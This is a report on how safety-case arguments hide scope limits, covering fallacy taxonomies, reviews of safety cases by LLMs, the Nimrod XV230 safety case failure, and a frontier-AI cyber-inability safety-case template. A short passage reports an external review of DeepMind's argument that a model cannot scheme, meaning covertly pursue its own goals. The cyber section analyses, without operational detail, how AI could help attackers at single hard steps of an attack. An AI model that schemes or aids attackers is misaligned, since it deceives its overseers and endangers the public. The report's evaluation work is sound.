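The whole-airspace study outlines two arguments for the goal that "the airspace is safe". One covers individual geographic areas and the other covers the rules of air traffic management. Neither includes interactions between areas, such as a controller handing an aircraft over to a colleague in the next region.

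Suppose engineers show that each region of the airspace, R1 to Rn, is safe on its own. To conclude that the whole airspace is safe, they also need the premise that traffic passing between regions is safe. If two neighbouring regions each follow their own rules correctly but use different procedures at the border, every goal about a region can be true while the top goal is false. The missing premise has the same role as the statement that the hazard list is complete (H ⊆ L), and no element in the arguments contains it. A reader of the top goal would not suspect that the arguments cover only what happens inside each region.

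Fallacious composition is reasoning that a whole has some property because each part has it, without considering how the parts interact. Each reviewer flagged both recorded instances, making this the only type of fallacy in the study on which they agreed completely. This may be because recognising that aircraft cross borders takes less specialised knowledge than spotting a missing scenario for a nuclear waste repository. The airspace study was also preliminary, so there was still time to add the missing premise.

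### Fallacies that can hide an exclusion

After reading the three cases, Greenwell and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of fallacies for safety professionals without formal training in logic. They started from five general catalogues of 32 to 107 fallacies each. They removed types they thought unlikely in safety arguments, such as emotional appeals, and merged near-duplicates, which left 33 fallacies in eight categories.

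Four of these fallacies can easily hide a scope limit: omission of key evidence, oversimplification, suppressed quantification and vagueness. The paper defines the first two, and the others have their usual meanings in logic.

| Fallacy | What is wrong with the argument | An exclusion it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of key evidence | It seems complete but lacks evidence that it needs | Scenarios that an expert panel rejected |
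| Suppressed quantification | It doesn't specify whether a statement is about all, most or some | Temporary staff, in "Operators are trained" |
| Oversimplification | It uses evidence from a model without showing that the model matches the real system | Worn parts, if engineers simulated a new machine |
| Vagueness | It uses a term with no clear boundary | Unplanned uses, if nobody defines "routine use" |

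With suppressed quantification and vagueness, the exclusion is in the wording of the claim itself, so a reader could miss it even after reading every assumption and context element. Adding a definition or a word such as "all" would expose it. A clearly worded claim may still contain an omission or oversimplification, which the reader has to know something about the system to notice.

The paper's sample entry from the taxonomy covers arguing from ignorance, which means treating a claim as true because nobody has shown it to be false. The example begins "All of the credible hazards have been identified" and adds that there is no evidence of any other threat. According to Greenwell and colleagues, the argument would be sound if its author cited a sufficiently thorough search that had found no further hazards.

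SCSC's all-hazards assumption has almost the same wording, but GSN requires no search for it. Although GSN allows the assumption, a reviewer could object to it under the taxonomy's "unsupported assertions" category, which covers claims stated without evidence.

### What the counts do not measure

Greenwell and colleagues examined three safety cases to see whether fallacies were common in safety arguments, and the two reviewers flagged some in all three. The study is weaker evidence on scope limits, because the reviewers did not list the assumptions in each case, find out which ones anyone had validated, or test whether ordinary readers noticed the limits. Both reviewers co-wrote the paper and were looking for faults, so a manager reading the same documents to make a decision might well notice less.

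The sample is also small and selective. The researchers chose cases that were easy to follow, and for the two airspace documents they read only GSN diagrams, so a limit explained elsewhere in the text could look like an omission. They did not count the sound inferences, so the 45 fallacies cannot be converted into an error rate. They also did not connect any of the fallacies to an accident, whereas the inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft later connected a flawed safety case to that loss.

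Reviewers with better access to a case might find different problems. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Radioactive Waste Management* describes an international peer review, organised by the agency, of the same repository report. The reviewers sent Nagra written questions, met its staff twice and toured an underground laboratory.

### Newer lists of defeaters

In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) studied defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim, or a step in the argument, might be false. They searched two decades of literature and collected defeaters from six safety arguments in ten papers, including their own work on small drones. They sorted them into seven categories: logical fallacies, context, validity of evidence, requirements, structure, adversaries and uncertainty.

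Many of the examples consist of a goal followed by "unless", which makes the hidden condition visible. One goal is that the ground station will control the drone within the transmitter's range. A defeater in the adversarial category is that someone deliberately jams the signal, and one in the requirements category is that nobody designed the diagnostics to check the communications system. If the safety case answers neither, its claim holds only when there is no jamming and the communications system works, but the goal doesn't mention these conditions.

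The adversarial category is the most relevant to arguments about attackers, but it has only one subtype, "malicious intent". A reviewer could use it as a reminder to ask about attackers in general, but it doesn't distinguish an amateur from a state intelligence service. Gohar and colleagues also left out suppressed quantification and oversimplification, two of the four fallacies that easily hide exclusions. For logical fallacies they used three older categories (relevance, acceptability and sufficiency). Greenwell and colleagues had tried these categories and replaced them because they were little help to someone who did not already know which fallacy to look for.

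Gohar and colleagues state that assurance cases often contain implicit assumptions and that overlooking them can lead to false confidence. This is plausible, but one of the two works they cite for it is the 2006 study, which did not count assumptions. Their own survey shows that certain kinds of defeater occur, but not how often they occur or how often reviewers miss them. They leave user studies to future work.

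A later paper from the same group, *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), proposes a standard form for recording a defeater, including a field for the assumptions behind it. Its drone example challenges the claim that a detection system reliably identifies all nearby airborne hazards. The original argument assumed that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable. But combining badly calibrated sensors amplifies their shared errors, so the backup is weakest when the drone needs it, as with common mode failures. A second example, about a molecular program (computation carried out by DNA), revealed assumptions about reaction speeds that the original argument relied on but did not record.

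These examples show that filling in such a form can uncover an unwritten assumption. However, the people who designed the form also filled it in, and no control group looked for assumptions without it. Gohar and colleagues warn that authors could leave out awkward defeaters to make a case look stronger. The 2006 taxonomy excluded deliberate deception on the assumption that it does not occur in safety arguments.

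### Detecting fallacies by computer

In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues proposed translating the text in GSN elements into predicate logic so that software could search it for known patterns of error. They took their vocabulary from the whole-airspace study that Greenwell and colleagues had reviewed.

One of their rules applies directly to scope limits. The statement isSafe(system(x), condition1) means that system x is safe under a certain condition, and isSafe(system(x)) means that it is safe without restriction. The software would treat any step from the first to the second as invalid, so it could detect when an author drops a limit before reaching the main claim. To detect fallacious composition, it would search for an argument that a system is safe because its components are, then check for a statement that the components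 do not interact.

The software can check whether such a statement is present but not whether it is true. An author could satisfy the composition rule by adding "there are no interactions between regions" without any evidence. Graydon makes this objection to formal checking in general. He went through the seven types of fallacy in the 2006 study and concluded that none is strictly formal, so a computer could not detect any of them from the form of the argument alone. A theorem prover has no information about how air traffic regions interact or what evidence a repository needs.

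The same limit applies to hazard lists. Adding the premise "all hazards have been identified" can make the argument logically valid, but as Graydon points out, this only moves the uncertainty into the premise, which a proof checker cannot test.

Yuan and colleagues left the fallacies of omitting key evidence and arguing from ignorance for later work. They acknowledged that they had not adequately evaluated their method and suggested running it on the cases from the 2006 study. The airspace case would be an easy test, because the vocabulary came from the same document.

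### Language models as reviewers

Language models can read the text of a safety case without first translating it into logic. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to review four published GSN cases, including one for a pain-relief pump. Each model reviewed every case against four steps of the GSN review process, with three prompt styles and five runs of each, for a total of 960 reviews.

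DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the goal "'Overinfusion' is mitigated" had no supporting evidence and suggested adding test results. But all four models sometimes made things up, such as elements that were not in the case. They also sometimes failed at the clerical task of listing every duplicated label, even when the prompt told them to.

Each model also rated the cases from 1 (correct) to 5 (totally flawed). The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. The values ran from −0.16 to 0.15, so one model's rating was little help in predicting another's. This measure treats a difference of one point as full disagreement, so it may understate how close the ratings were.

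The main gap is that Yu and colleagues had no list of the real faults in each case, so they could not calculate what share of the faults a model found or what share of its objections were correct. Instead, one assessor scored each review for informativeness, coherence and usefulness. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so the hallucinations may be less common now, but measuring a newer model's accuracy would still require a list of the real faults. The published scores also don't separate assumptions from other elements. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with the pump by finding an unsupported goal, not an unsupported assumption.

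Another approach is to have a model generate defeaters and have people rate them. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, an earlier project, produced 171 defeaters for two industrial cases, an adaptive cruise control system and the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. According to *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), human reviewers scored each component of a defeater 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. The scores cover only the defeaters that the model generated, so they don't measure how many important ones it missed.

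In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked on NASA's behalf for scientific support for such uses. According to Yu and colleagues, Graydon and Lehman concluded that a definite answer would require more research.

### Experiments on human reviewers

Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials in which students and professional engineers would mark the fallacious arguments in a set. A control group would work without the taxonomy. None of the later papers on fallacies and defeaters described here reports results from such a trial. Graydon, writing after the 2006 study, said it was still unknown how well people can spot formal fallacies, and he proposed experiments of his own. One would measure how consistently assessors judge whether evidence is sufficient. He points out that if their answers differ widely, at least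 some must be wrong.

There is better evidence about what reviewers do than about how well they do it. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners. Twelve had used counterarguments to challenge a case, and some relied on checklists. One participant considered an open discussion between several reviewers and the case's authors the best way to gain confidence, while others described limitations of review.

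*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) uses a procedure similar to the one from 2006. It reviews Google DeepMind's argument that a model is incapable of scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals of its own. The argument is written in Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), a notation in which a side-claim attached to a step states what must hold for that step to work. The reviewers first checked whether the argument followed the rules of CAE and found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms and missing side-claims. Two of them then examined the logic of every element and listed the defeaters they found.

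A missing side-claim in CAE is close to a missing assumption in GSN, so this is direct evidence that a thorough review can find unstated conditions. But in the second step, the two team members each took a different branch of the argument and then criticised the other's work. Unlike the 2006 study, the review provides no independent readings of the same branch, so it can't be used to estimate what one reviewer would have missed.

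None of these studies isolates the effect of assumption elements. An experimenter could give two groups the same argument about a factory press. One group would see "Only trained operators use the press" in an oval beside the top goal, and the other would see the restriction in the goal itself. The experimenter would then ask both groups whether the argument shows that the press is safe for an untrained visitor. The difference between their answers would measure how much the position of a scope limit affects whether readers notice it.

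## The Nimrod aircraft safety case and the review after the crash

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft of the Royal Air Force (RAF), caught fire and exploded over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. All 14 service personnel on board died. The Nimrod fleet's safety case, finished by 2005, contained false statements about the compartment where the fire probably began. The inquiry concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the crash.

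Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the executive summary. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates UK military flying, goes through the false statements one by one in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*.

### Fuel and hot air in one compartment

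The fire probably began in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment low in the fuselage that should have contained no fuel. According to the executive summary, manufacturers introduced the crucial design flaws at three stages. In about 1969, Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried hot air through the bay. In about 1979, British Aerospace added the supplementary conditioning pack (SCP), an extra air-conditioning system that took air from the duct. In about 1989, the company fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment.

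Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling. It would have left through a blow-off valve just ahead of the bay, run back along the outside of the fuselage and entered the bay through joints or seals. There it ignited on the duct, which could reach 400 degrees. The next most likely source was a leak from a coupling, the joint between two fuel pipes. An earlier RAF Board of Inquiry had considered the two sources equally likely. The crew could not reach the fire, and the bay had no automatic system to put it out.

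If the overflow explanation is right, no part of the aircraft failed, because the valve and the duct both worked as designed. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, called the crash "a pure technical failure". That description fits the overflow explanation only if "technical failure" includes faulty design. An engineer who calculated only how often each component fails would not have found the hazard.

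### Four statements about the bay

The safety case contained four statements that, if true, would have made a serious fire in the bay very unlikely. The Military Aviation Authority compares them with the facts.

| Statement in the safety case | The actual aircraft | Who could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the zone | The zone had neither | Anyone who inspected the bay or its drawings |
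| The cross-feed duct is in use only during engine start | The duct routinely supplied the extra air conditioning throughout flight | Aircrew |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and did not cover some parts at all | Maintainers |
| Fuel pipe leaks are improbable, with a coupling leaking once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 | Maintainers, from their leak records |

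A fatal fire in the bay requires fuel, a surface hot enough to ignite it and no way to put it out. Together, the four statements ruled out all three conditions, so a reader who doubted one statement could still rely on the others. The Military Aviation Authority warns that the false claim about fire suppression could also have discouraged people from thinking harder about the hazard.

The estimated leak rate was far below what maintainers saw, which was one leak a fortnight, or 26 a year. If the couplings on a whole aircraft leaked once in a million flying hours, 26 leaks a year would require about 3,000 Nimrods flying continuously. If the rate applied to each coupling separately, the gap would be smaller, but maintainers would still have questioned the word "improbable".

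Even a correct leak rate would have covered only one source of fuel. The safety case did not identify the blow-off valve as a danger to the bay, although the RAF knew from earlier flights that fuel could escape through the valve during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage. As in the all-hazards example, the engineers' list omitted a credible hazard (H ⊄ L), but here the fleet had already encountered it.

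### From "Open" to "Tolerable"

The statement about engine start is an assumption about how people use the aircraft. If it had been true, the duct would have been hot only for short periods, and seldom during refuelling. It had been false since about 1979, when British Aerospace added the air-conditioning pack. The company's successor, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case.

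Nimrod crews could have pointed this out, but according to Haddon-Cave, none of the operators at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, helped to prepare the safety case, and very few knew it existed. They could not easily have looked it up, because the only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

Hazard H73 in the safety case was the catastrophic fire hazard from the duct. BAE Systems did not assess it properly and left it both "Open" and "Unclassified". Across the safety case, the company left 40% of hazards open and 30% unclassified. These percentages overlap because hazards such as H73 count towards both.

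BAE Systems' baseline safety case reports recorded the status of the hazards. Many of the unfinished entries contained only a vague recommendation for "further work". A careful reader could have seen how much remained to be done, but the people who approved the reports relied on meetings instead. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task and, according to the review's executive summary, deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished. Haddon-Cave later recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon.

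Two other organisations should have caught the problem. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) group responsible for the aircraft, did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of them. QinetiQ's failure was more basic than the misreadings in Graydon's thought experiment, and no change to the notation would have prevented it.

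The project team then dealt with the hazards that BAE Systems had left unfinished and classified H73 as "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, George Baber, who led the team, said that it had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable" and that a higher grade would have warranted further action. This change was worse for later readers than the original gap, because they could tell from "Open" that the assessment was incomplete, but "Tolerable" implied that a competent person had completed it.

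The executive summary does not list the team's grounds for the rating, beyond calling them inadequate, flawed and unrealistic. If the team relied on the statement about the duct, the full claim would have been roughly:

> The risk of fire in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay is tolerable, provided that crews use the cross-feed duct only during engine start.

A Nimrod crew member could have rejected that sentence without any training in safety analysis, whereas the word "Tolerable" alone contained no specific claim to dispute.

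In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, the SCP duct on another Nimrod, XV227, ruptured in service. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

### The belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to document what they already believed. The assumption was an attitude shared by all three organisations, so a reviewer could not have found it by checking the assumption elements in a diagram.

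The Nimrod's long record of successful flights was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. The aircraft had carried permanent refuelling equipment only since about 1989, so earlier flights did not test the dangerous combination. Those flights also took place when the aircraft were newer and the RAF used them less heavily than it did from the late 1990s. If a fleet flies N hours without a certain type of accident, the standard 95% upper limit on the rate of that accident is about 3/N per hour. Even a fleet with 300,000 hours and no fires could therefore have a fire rate as high as one in 100,000 hours, which is ten times the safety case's estimated rate for coupling leaks.

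The attitude also had causes outside the safety case. Chapter 13 of the review, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes years of reorganisation at the MOD and a target to cut the logistics organisation's output costs by 20%. In 1998, a team reviewing the Nimrod fleet's airworthiness warned of falling resources and rising demands. Notes of a meeting that September dismissed the team's concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave judged these pressures a significant cause of the loss, and said they partly explained but did not excuse the failures of individuals in the project team.

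His conclusion that a competent safety case would have saved XV230 is counterfactual, but it is strong because correcting the false statements required no new science. The necessary facts were in the maintenance data, the crews' experience and the aircraft itself.

### What Haddon-Cave said about GSN

Haddon-Cave's criticism of GSN concerns military safety cases in general. In a list of twelve shortcomings, he complained that outside consultants with little practical knowledge of an aircraft produced large amounts of paperwork, including "outsized" GSN charts. Neither the executive summary nor the Military Aviation Authority's account of the Nimrod errors mentions GSN in connection with the Nimrod Safety Case. The false statement about fire suppression would have been false in any format, so the accident is poor evidence against GSN.

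In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave also warned that a GSN diagram that starts from the goal of proving a system safe can become a "self-fulfilling prophesy". He described that goal as part of a "fault-tree analysis" intended to prove the subject "fault free", which confuses GSN with a technique that can supply evidence for it. The top goal in GSN is usually that a system is acceptably safe, not that it has no faults. His concern still applies, because an author who starts with the conclusion may look only for support.

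He also warned about complexity. He had seen GSN drawings that were yards long, and thought that people could find "a false comfort in complexity". His remark is based on experience rather than a study of readers, but it is consistent with the way readers can lose sight of scope limits when an argument runs over many pages.

Tim Kelly had already raised similar concerns in his 2008 article *Are Safety Cases Working?*, which Haddon-Cave recommended. One of Kelly's seven "traps" is the illusion of pictures, in which colourful, hyperlinked diagrams make authors and readers overconfident. Another is the approximation to the truth. His example is a GSN goal stating that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated", with the hazard log as its evidence, when the real argument is less straightforward.

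That trap closely fits the Nimrod safety case, whatever its format. Someone could have drawn such a goal above a hazard log with 40% of its entries open, and the diagram would have looked complete. A reviewer following SCSC's fifth review step, the audit of evidence, would find the mismatch only by opening the log.

### Risk cases instead of safety cases

Haddon-Cave recommended that the MOD keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to emphasise that they are meant to manage risk, not to assume safety. Each type of aircraft would have a single concise risk case throughout its life, supported by one risk register. The regulator would own the risk case, and either the regulator or the armed services would write it instead of outsourcing it to industry. Front-line operators and maintainers would have a major role.

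He summarised his requirements in the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. A home-grown document would have involved people who knew how the duct worked in flight, and one that was accessible and easy to understand would have given other crews a chance to object to the statement about the duct.

Shortening the safety case is a less certain remedy. Haddon-Cave quoted Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, as saying that a safety case need only point to the methods used and to where readers can find the details. A short document is easier to read, but it can leave a restriction in a report that nobody opens, just as a GSN context element can. Haddon-Cave also wanted safety cases to have their workings visible on the outside, like the Pompidou Centre in Paris. To meet both aims, an author has to shorten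 the supporting detail but keep the conditions on the main claim.

He endorsed advice from Kelly and John McDermid of the University of York. They observed that systems normally enter service with limitations, so a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should show where more work is needed. An open hazard such as H73 then becomes part of what the case has to report. If the case instead claims that the aircraft is safe, the hazard is embarrassing, and whoever writes the case has a reason to play it down.

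The government adopted some of these ideas. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records plans for a military aviation authority and changes to airworthiness management. The resulting authority still uses the term "safety case" and defines it as an argument that a system is safe. It also departs from the recommendation on ownership, since a senior commander on the operating side owns the safety case for an aircraft in RAF service. This keeps the regulator separate from the people who write the argument it assesses.

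Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and other supporters also distinguished the method from its misuse. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* concludes that safety cases are worthless unless safety is embedded in engineering and operations. The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, includes an appendix on the Nimrod shortcomings and traps in its guide for inspectors. Sujan (2016) notes the more basic objection that some studies had found a lack of evidence that safety cases work as a tool for regulatory oversight. The Nimrod review shows the harm a bad safety case can do, but it cannot settle that question because Haddon-Cave had no similar fleet without a safety case to compare.

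Progress since the review has been uneven. The Military Aviation Authority reports that safety cases too often still stored evidence without linking it to the main claim. Its audits also found that people had a poor understanding of how to develop and use a robust safety case.

### Current defence guidance on assumptions

UK defence guidance now addresses several of the errors in the Nimrod case. The Military Aviation Authority tells authors to define the operating context before they build the argument, and to give the intended operators enough influence over the definition. They can then check whether the argument still applies when the use of the aircraft changes. The completed case must represent the aircraft as designed, maintained and operated, and the statement about engine start does not represent it as operated.

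The Ministry of Defence's (MOD) *SMP11. Hazard Log* requires the log to include a description of the system and its scope of use. Every hazard's entry must contain either a recommendation for further action or a formal record of why the MOD accepts the risk, including the reasons for considering it as low as reasonably practicable. This would make it harder to leave H73 open without explanation, but would not prevent someone from accepting the hazard on false grounds, as the project team did.

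The Ministry of Defence's procedures in *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* include one section on caveats and how to remove them, and another on reviewing and approving assumptions. Approval at least gives a named person a chance to ask where an assumption came from, but its value depends on that person doing more than the people who signed off the Nimrod reports.

The most useful rule for GSN authors is in the Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, which says that when a claim rests on assumptions early in a project, engineers should use testing and analysis to replace them with evidence. The MOD therefore treats at least the early assumptions as temporary, which SCSC's standard does not. But the MOD's guidance is less strict elsewhere, where it lists assumptions among the things that can serve as evidence for a claim.

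The same guidance advises authors to put limits in the goal itself. It describes "System X is acceptably Safe" as less powerful than a version that adds "to operate within Operating Concept Y", and calls for a context element to explain the added words. It also warns that GSN can give an "unrealistic impression of rigour", and that reviewers find it harder to identify omissions than to check what an author has included.

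Its worked example has this kind of gap. The partial argument concludes that System X is acceptably safe within Operating Concept Y because the engineers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated "all identified hazards". For the Nimrod, those words would have excluded the overflow from the blow-off valve, the most likely source of the fuel that destroyed XV230.

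## A template for arguing that an AI model cannot help cyberattackers

In November 2024, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute published *Safety case template for frontier AI*. It outlines how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because, even without safeguards, it lacks the ability to help attackers. The researchers call this an inability argument and chose it as the simplest and best understood kind. The template is an early attempt, written for a hypothetical system, and contains no test results.

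The template no longer fits the most capable models, because frontier models in 2026 have strong hacking abilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI systems can now support attackers at several steps of an attack. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) thought that an inability argument might be adequate for the models of the time, but that more capable models would need stronger arguments. Arguments for those models rest on safeguards meant to stop attackers from using the models' abilities. The 2024 template is still detailed enough to trace where the argument stops covering each kind of attacker.

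### Claims, arguments and evidence

Goemans and colleagues drew the template in Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE) because they found it visually simpler than GSN. The notation comes from Adelard, a London safety consultancy, whose *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* lists its three elements. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. An argument describes how the author supports the claim, and evidence is a reference to something like a test report.

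CAE has no context element. An author can explain terms and scope inside the claim, as in Adelard's example "System X is adequately safe during the shut down phase of operation", so that anyone who reads the claim also sees its limit. But an author who prefers a short claim can put the definitions elsewhere. Goemans and colleagues put theirs in an appendix and capitalise the defined terms in the diagram, which is close to Graydon's advice to make such terms look different.

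The conditions for an argument step go in a side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain its logic as part of Assurance 2.0, a stricter method based on CAE. Suppose an author splits a claim C into sub-claims S1 to Sn and attaches a side-claim W. The step is valid if C must be true whenever the sub-claims and the side-claim are all true:

> S1 ∧ S2 ∧ … ∧ Sn ∧ W ⇒ C

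If the sub-claims are about individual hazards, W has to state that the engineers identified every hazard (H ⊆ L) and considered them in combination as well as one by one.

An author cannot attach evidence to a GSN assumption, but can support a side-claim with evidence, for example that the engineers diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. The author can also leave the side-claim as an explicit assumption, which a reviewer can challenge with a defeater. Neither option helps if the side-claim is missing. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, which influenced the cyber template, write that they "often omit the side claim for conciseness", although a real case would need it.

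### From the objective to a hacking test

The template starts with an objective for the whole system and narrows it to a claim about cyber risk, C1.1. One line of argument then leads from that claim to a test result. A label ending in x marks a side-claim.

| Claim | What it states | What the step below it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| C1.1 | Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Conventional and novel attacks cover all the attacks that matter (C2.x) |
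| C2.1 | The system would not uplift attackers who use conventional attacks | The developer chose the right risk models (C3.x) |
| C3.1 | The system cannot uplift a technical non-expert in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure | The test tasks and pass marks are adequate (C4.x) |
| C4.1, C4.2 | The system stays within the pass marks on two sets of tasks | The evaluators chose suitable kinds of test (C6.x) and drew out the system's full ability (C7.x) |
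| C7.1 | The system did not score higher than a cybersecurity apprentice | The test results and an independent review of them |

A risk model in the template combines a threat actor, a method and a target. In C3.1 the threat actor is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The method is finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and the target is infrastructure such as power or water supply.

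Goemans and colleagues define "uplift" as enabling an attacker to perform like one in a higher tier. The next tier up from the technical non-expert is the cybersecurity apprentice, who has one to three years of professional experience but no more money or time than the non-expert. The claim is therefore that the system cannot make up for the non-expert's lack of that experience.

Evaluators can't test this by having a data analyst attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks. These are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the system must break into a practice target to find a hidden string. Ideally, the evaluators also give the tasks to non-experts and apprentices to see how each group scores.

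The wording of the last claim is slightly too weak. A system that scores the same as an apprentice "did not score higher", so C7.1 is true, but someone using it might perform at an apprentice's level, which C3.1 rules out. Requiring a score below the apprentice's could fix this.

The other branch of the template, about novel attacks, relies on the developer's response rather than the model's inability. Nobody can test a system on attacks that nobody has thought of, so the developer promises to monitor for them, revise the safety case and, in an emergency, take the system offline. Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters. Harm may occur faster than the developer can respond, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Withdrawal is also ineffective for an open-source model, because people can keep using and sharing their copies.

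Barrett, Fox and colleagues expanded this branch into a claim that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. The sub-claims set time limits for detection, revision of the safety case and shutdown. Their side-claim states that each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends. Without it, the developer could miss the seven-day limit even if every team met its deadline. The researchers gave the three sub-claims illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. If the sub-claims are independent and the side-claim is certain, the probability that all three hold is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.43.

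### The easiest risk models

Claim C2.1 is about threat actors in general, and Goemans and colleagues list seven tiers of them, from a non-technical novice to a well-resourced nation state. Combining every tier with every method and target would produce too many risk models to test. Goemans and colleagues say developers should look for all unacceptable risk models but need not evaluate all of them, as long as they evaluate "at least the 'easiest' models", which require the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that if the system cannot enable those, other areas of high concern are unlikely.

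A developer who does only this minimum never tests whether the system helps an expert or a state. C2.1 still covers both, so the testing excludes them in practice without any statement that it does.

The inference is reasonable for a system that attackers use as a substitute for their own skill. If it performs worse than an apprentice at every step of an attack, an expert has little reason to use it. But a skilled attacker may need help with only one hard step. Suppose an attack has four steps, all of which must succeed. A non-expert has a 10% chance of completing each step. A skilled attacker has a 90% chance at the first, second and fourth steps but only 10% at the third. The AI system is useless except at the third step, where it raises either attacker's chance to 90%.

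| Attacker | Chance of success without the system | Chance of success with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | 0.1⁴ = 0.01% | 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.09% |
| Skilled attacker | 0.9³ × 0.1 ≈ 7% | 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% |

These invented figures show a ninefold increase for both attackers, but the non-expert still almost always fails, while the skilled attacker now usually succeeds. A trial in which non-experts attempted the whole attack would probably find no problem.

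The template's proxy tasks could reveal the danger at some steps but not others. One set of tasks directly measures skill at finding vulnerabilities, and a system this good at that step would probably beat the apprentice's score. Neither set measures skill at staying hidden after the break-in. Even when the tasks test a skill, an average score can hide it if the system is excellent at one rare kind of problem and poor at the rest.

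In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) give reasons to take the single hard step seriously. They looked for bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that demand especially large resources from the attacker. They argue that AI's main cyber risk is that it could greatly reduce the resources these stages require. They also found that existing evaluations focused on exploiting vulnerabilities and often neglected reconnaissance, evasion and keeping access to a hacked system.

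Their data included use of Google's Gemini by known advanced hacking groups from more than 20 countries. The recorded uses of AI in attacks include narrow requests, such as adding encryption to existing malware or signing a plug-in for Outlook. So attackers do ask for help with single steps, but the records do not show whether the answers made any attack succeed that would otherwise have failed.

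Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated that the best AI systems of the time increased the expected harm in seven of nine attack scenarios. In these estimates, AI did not consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse. This does not support using the least skilled attackers as a stand-in for everyone else, but it does not refute the inference either, because the inference requires only that a system useless to beginners is rarely of much use to others. The estimates are tentative. Human experts supplied them for one scenario, and the researchers relied on language models playing experts for the rest. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

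### Gains that do not count as uplift

The definition of uplift removes more attackers from the argument. Attackers gain uplift only if AI moves them to a higher tier, so an expert who uses AI to attack ten times as many companies with the same skill gains none. A moderately resourced nation state that uses AI to complete in weeks an operation that used to take months probably gains none either.

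A well-resourced nation state, which may spend up to $1 billion on an operation, is already in the top tier, so by definition no AI system can uplift it. C2.1 is therefore true of such a state however much the system helps it. A reader can discover this only by combining two entries in the appendix.

Murray and colleagues use a broader scheme that would capture these gains. They separate a higher chance of success (efficacy uplift), a larger number of attacks (volume uplift) and the ability to attack bigger or better-defended victims (target uplift). Goemans and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem in their conclusion, where they call for a framework that also covers larger and more frequent attacks.

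### Three unsupported completeness claims

Several of the side-claims state that a list is complete. Goemans and colleagues propose evidence for some of these claims. For example, an outside authority could review the choice of risk models. But they leave C2.x, C5.x and C8.x each "as an assumption unsupported by evidence".

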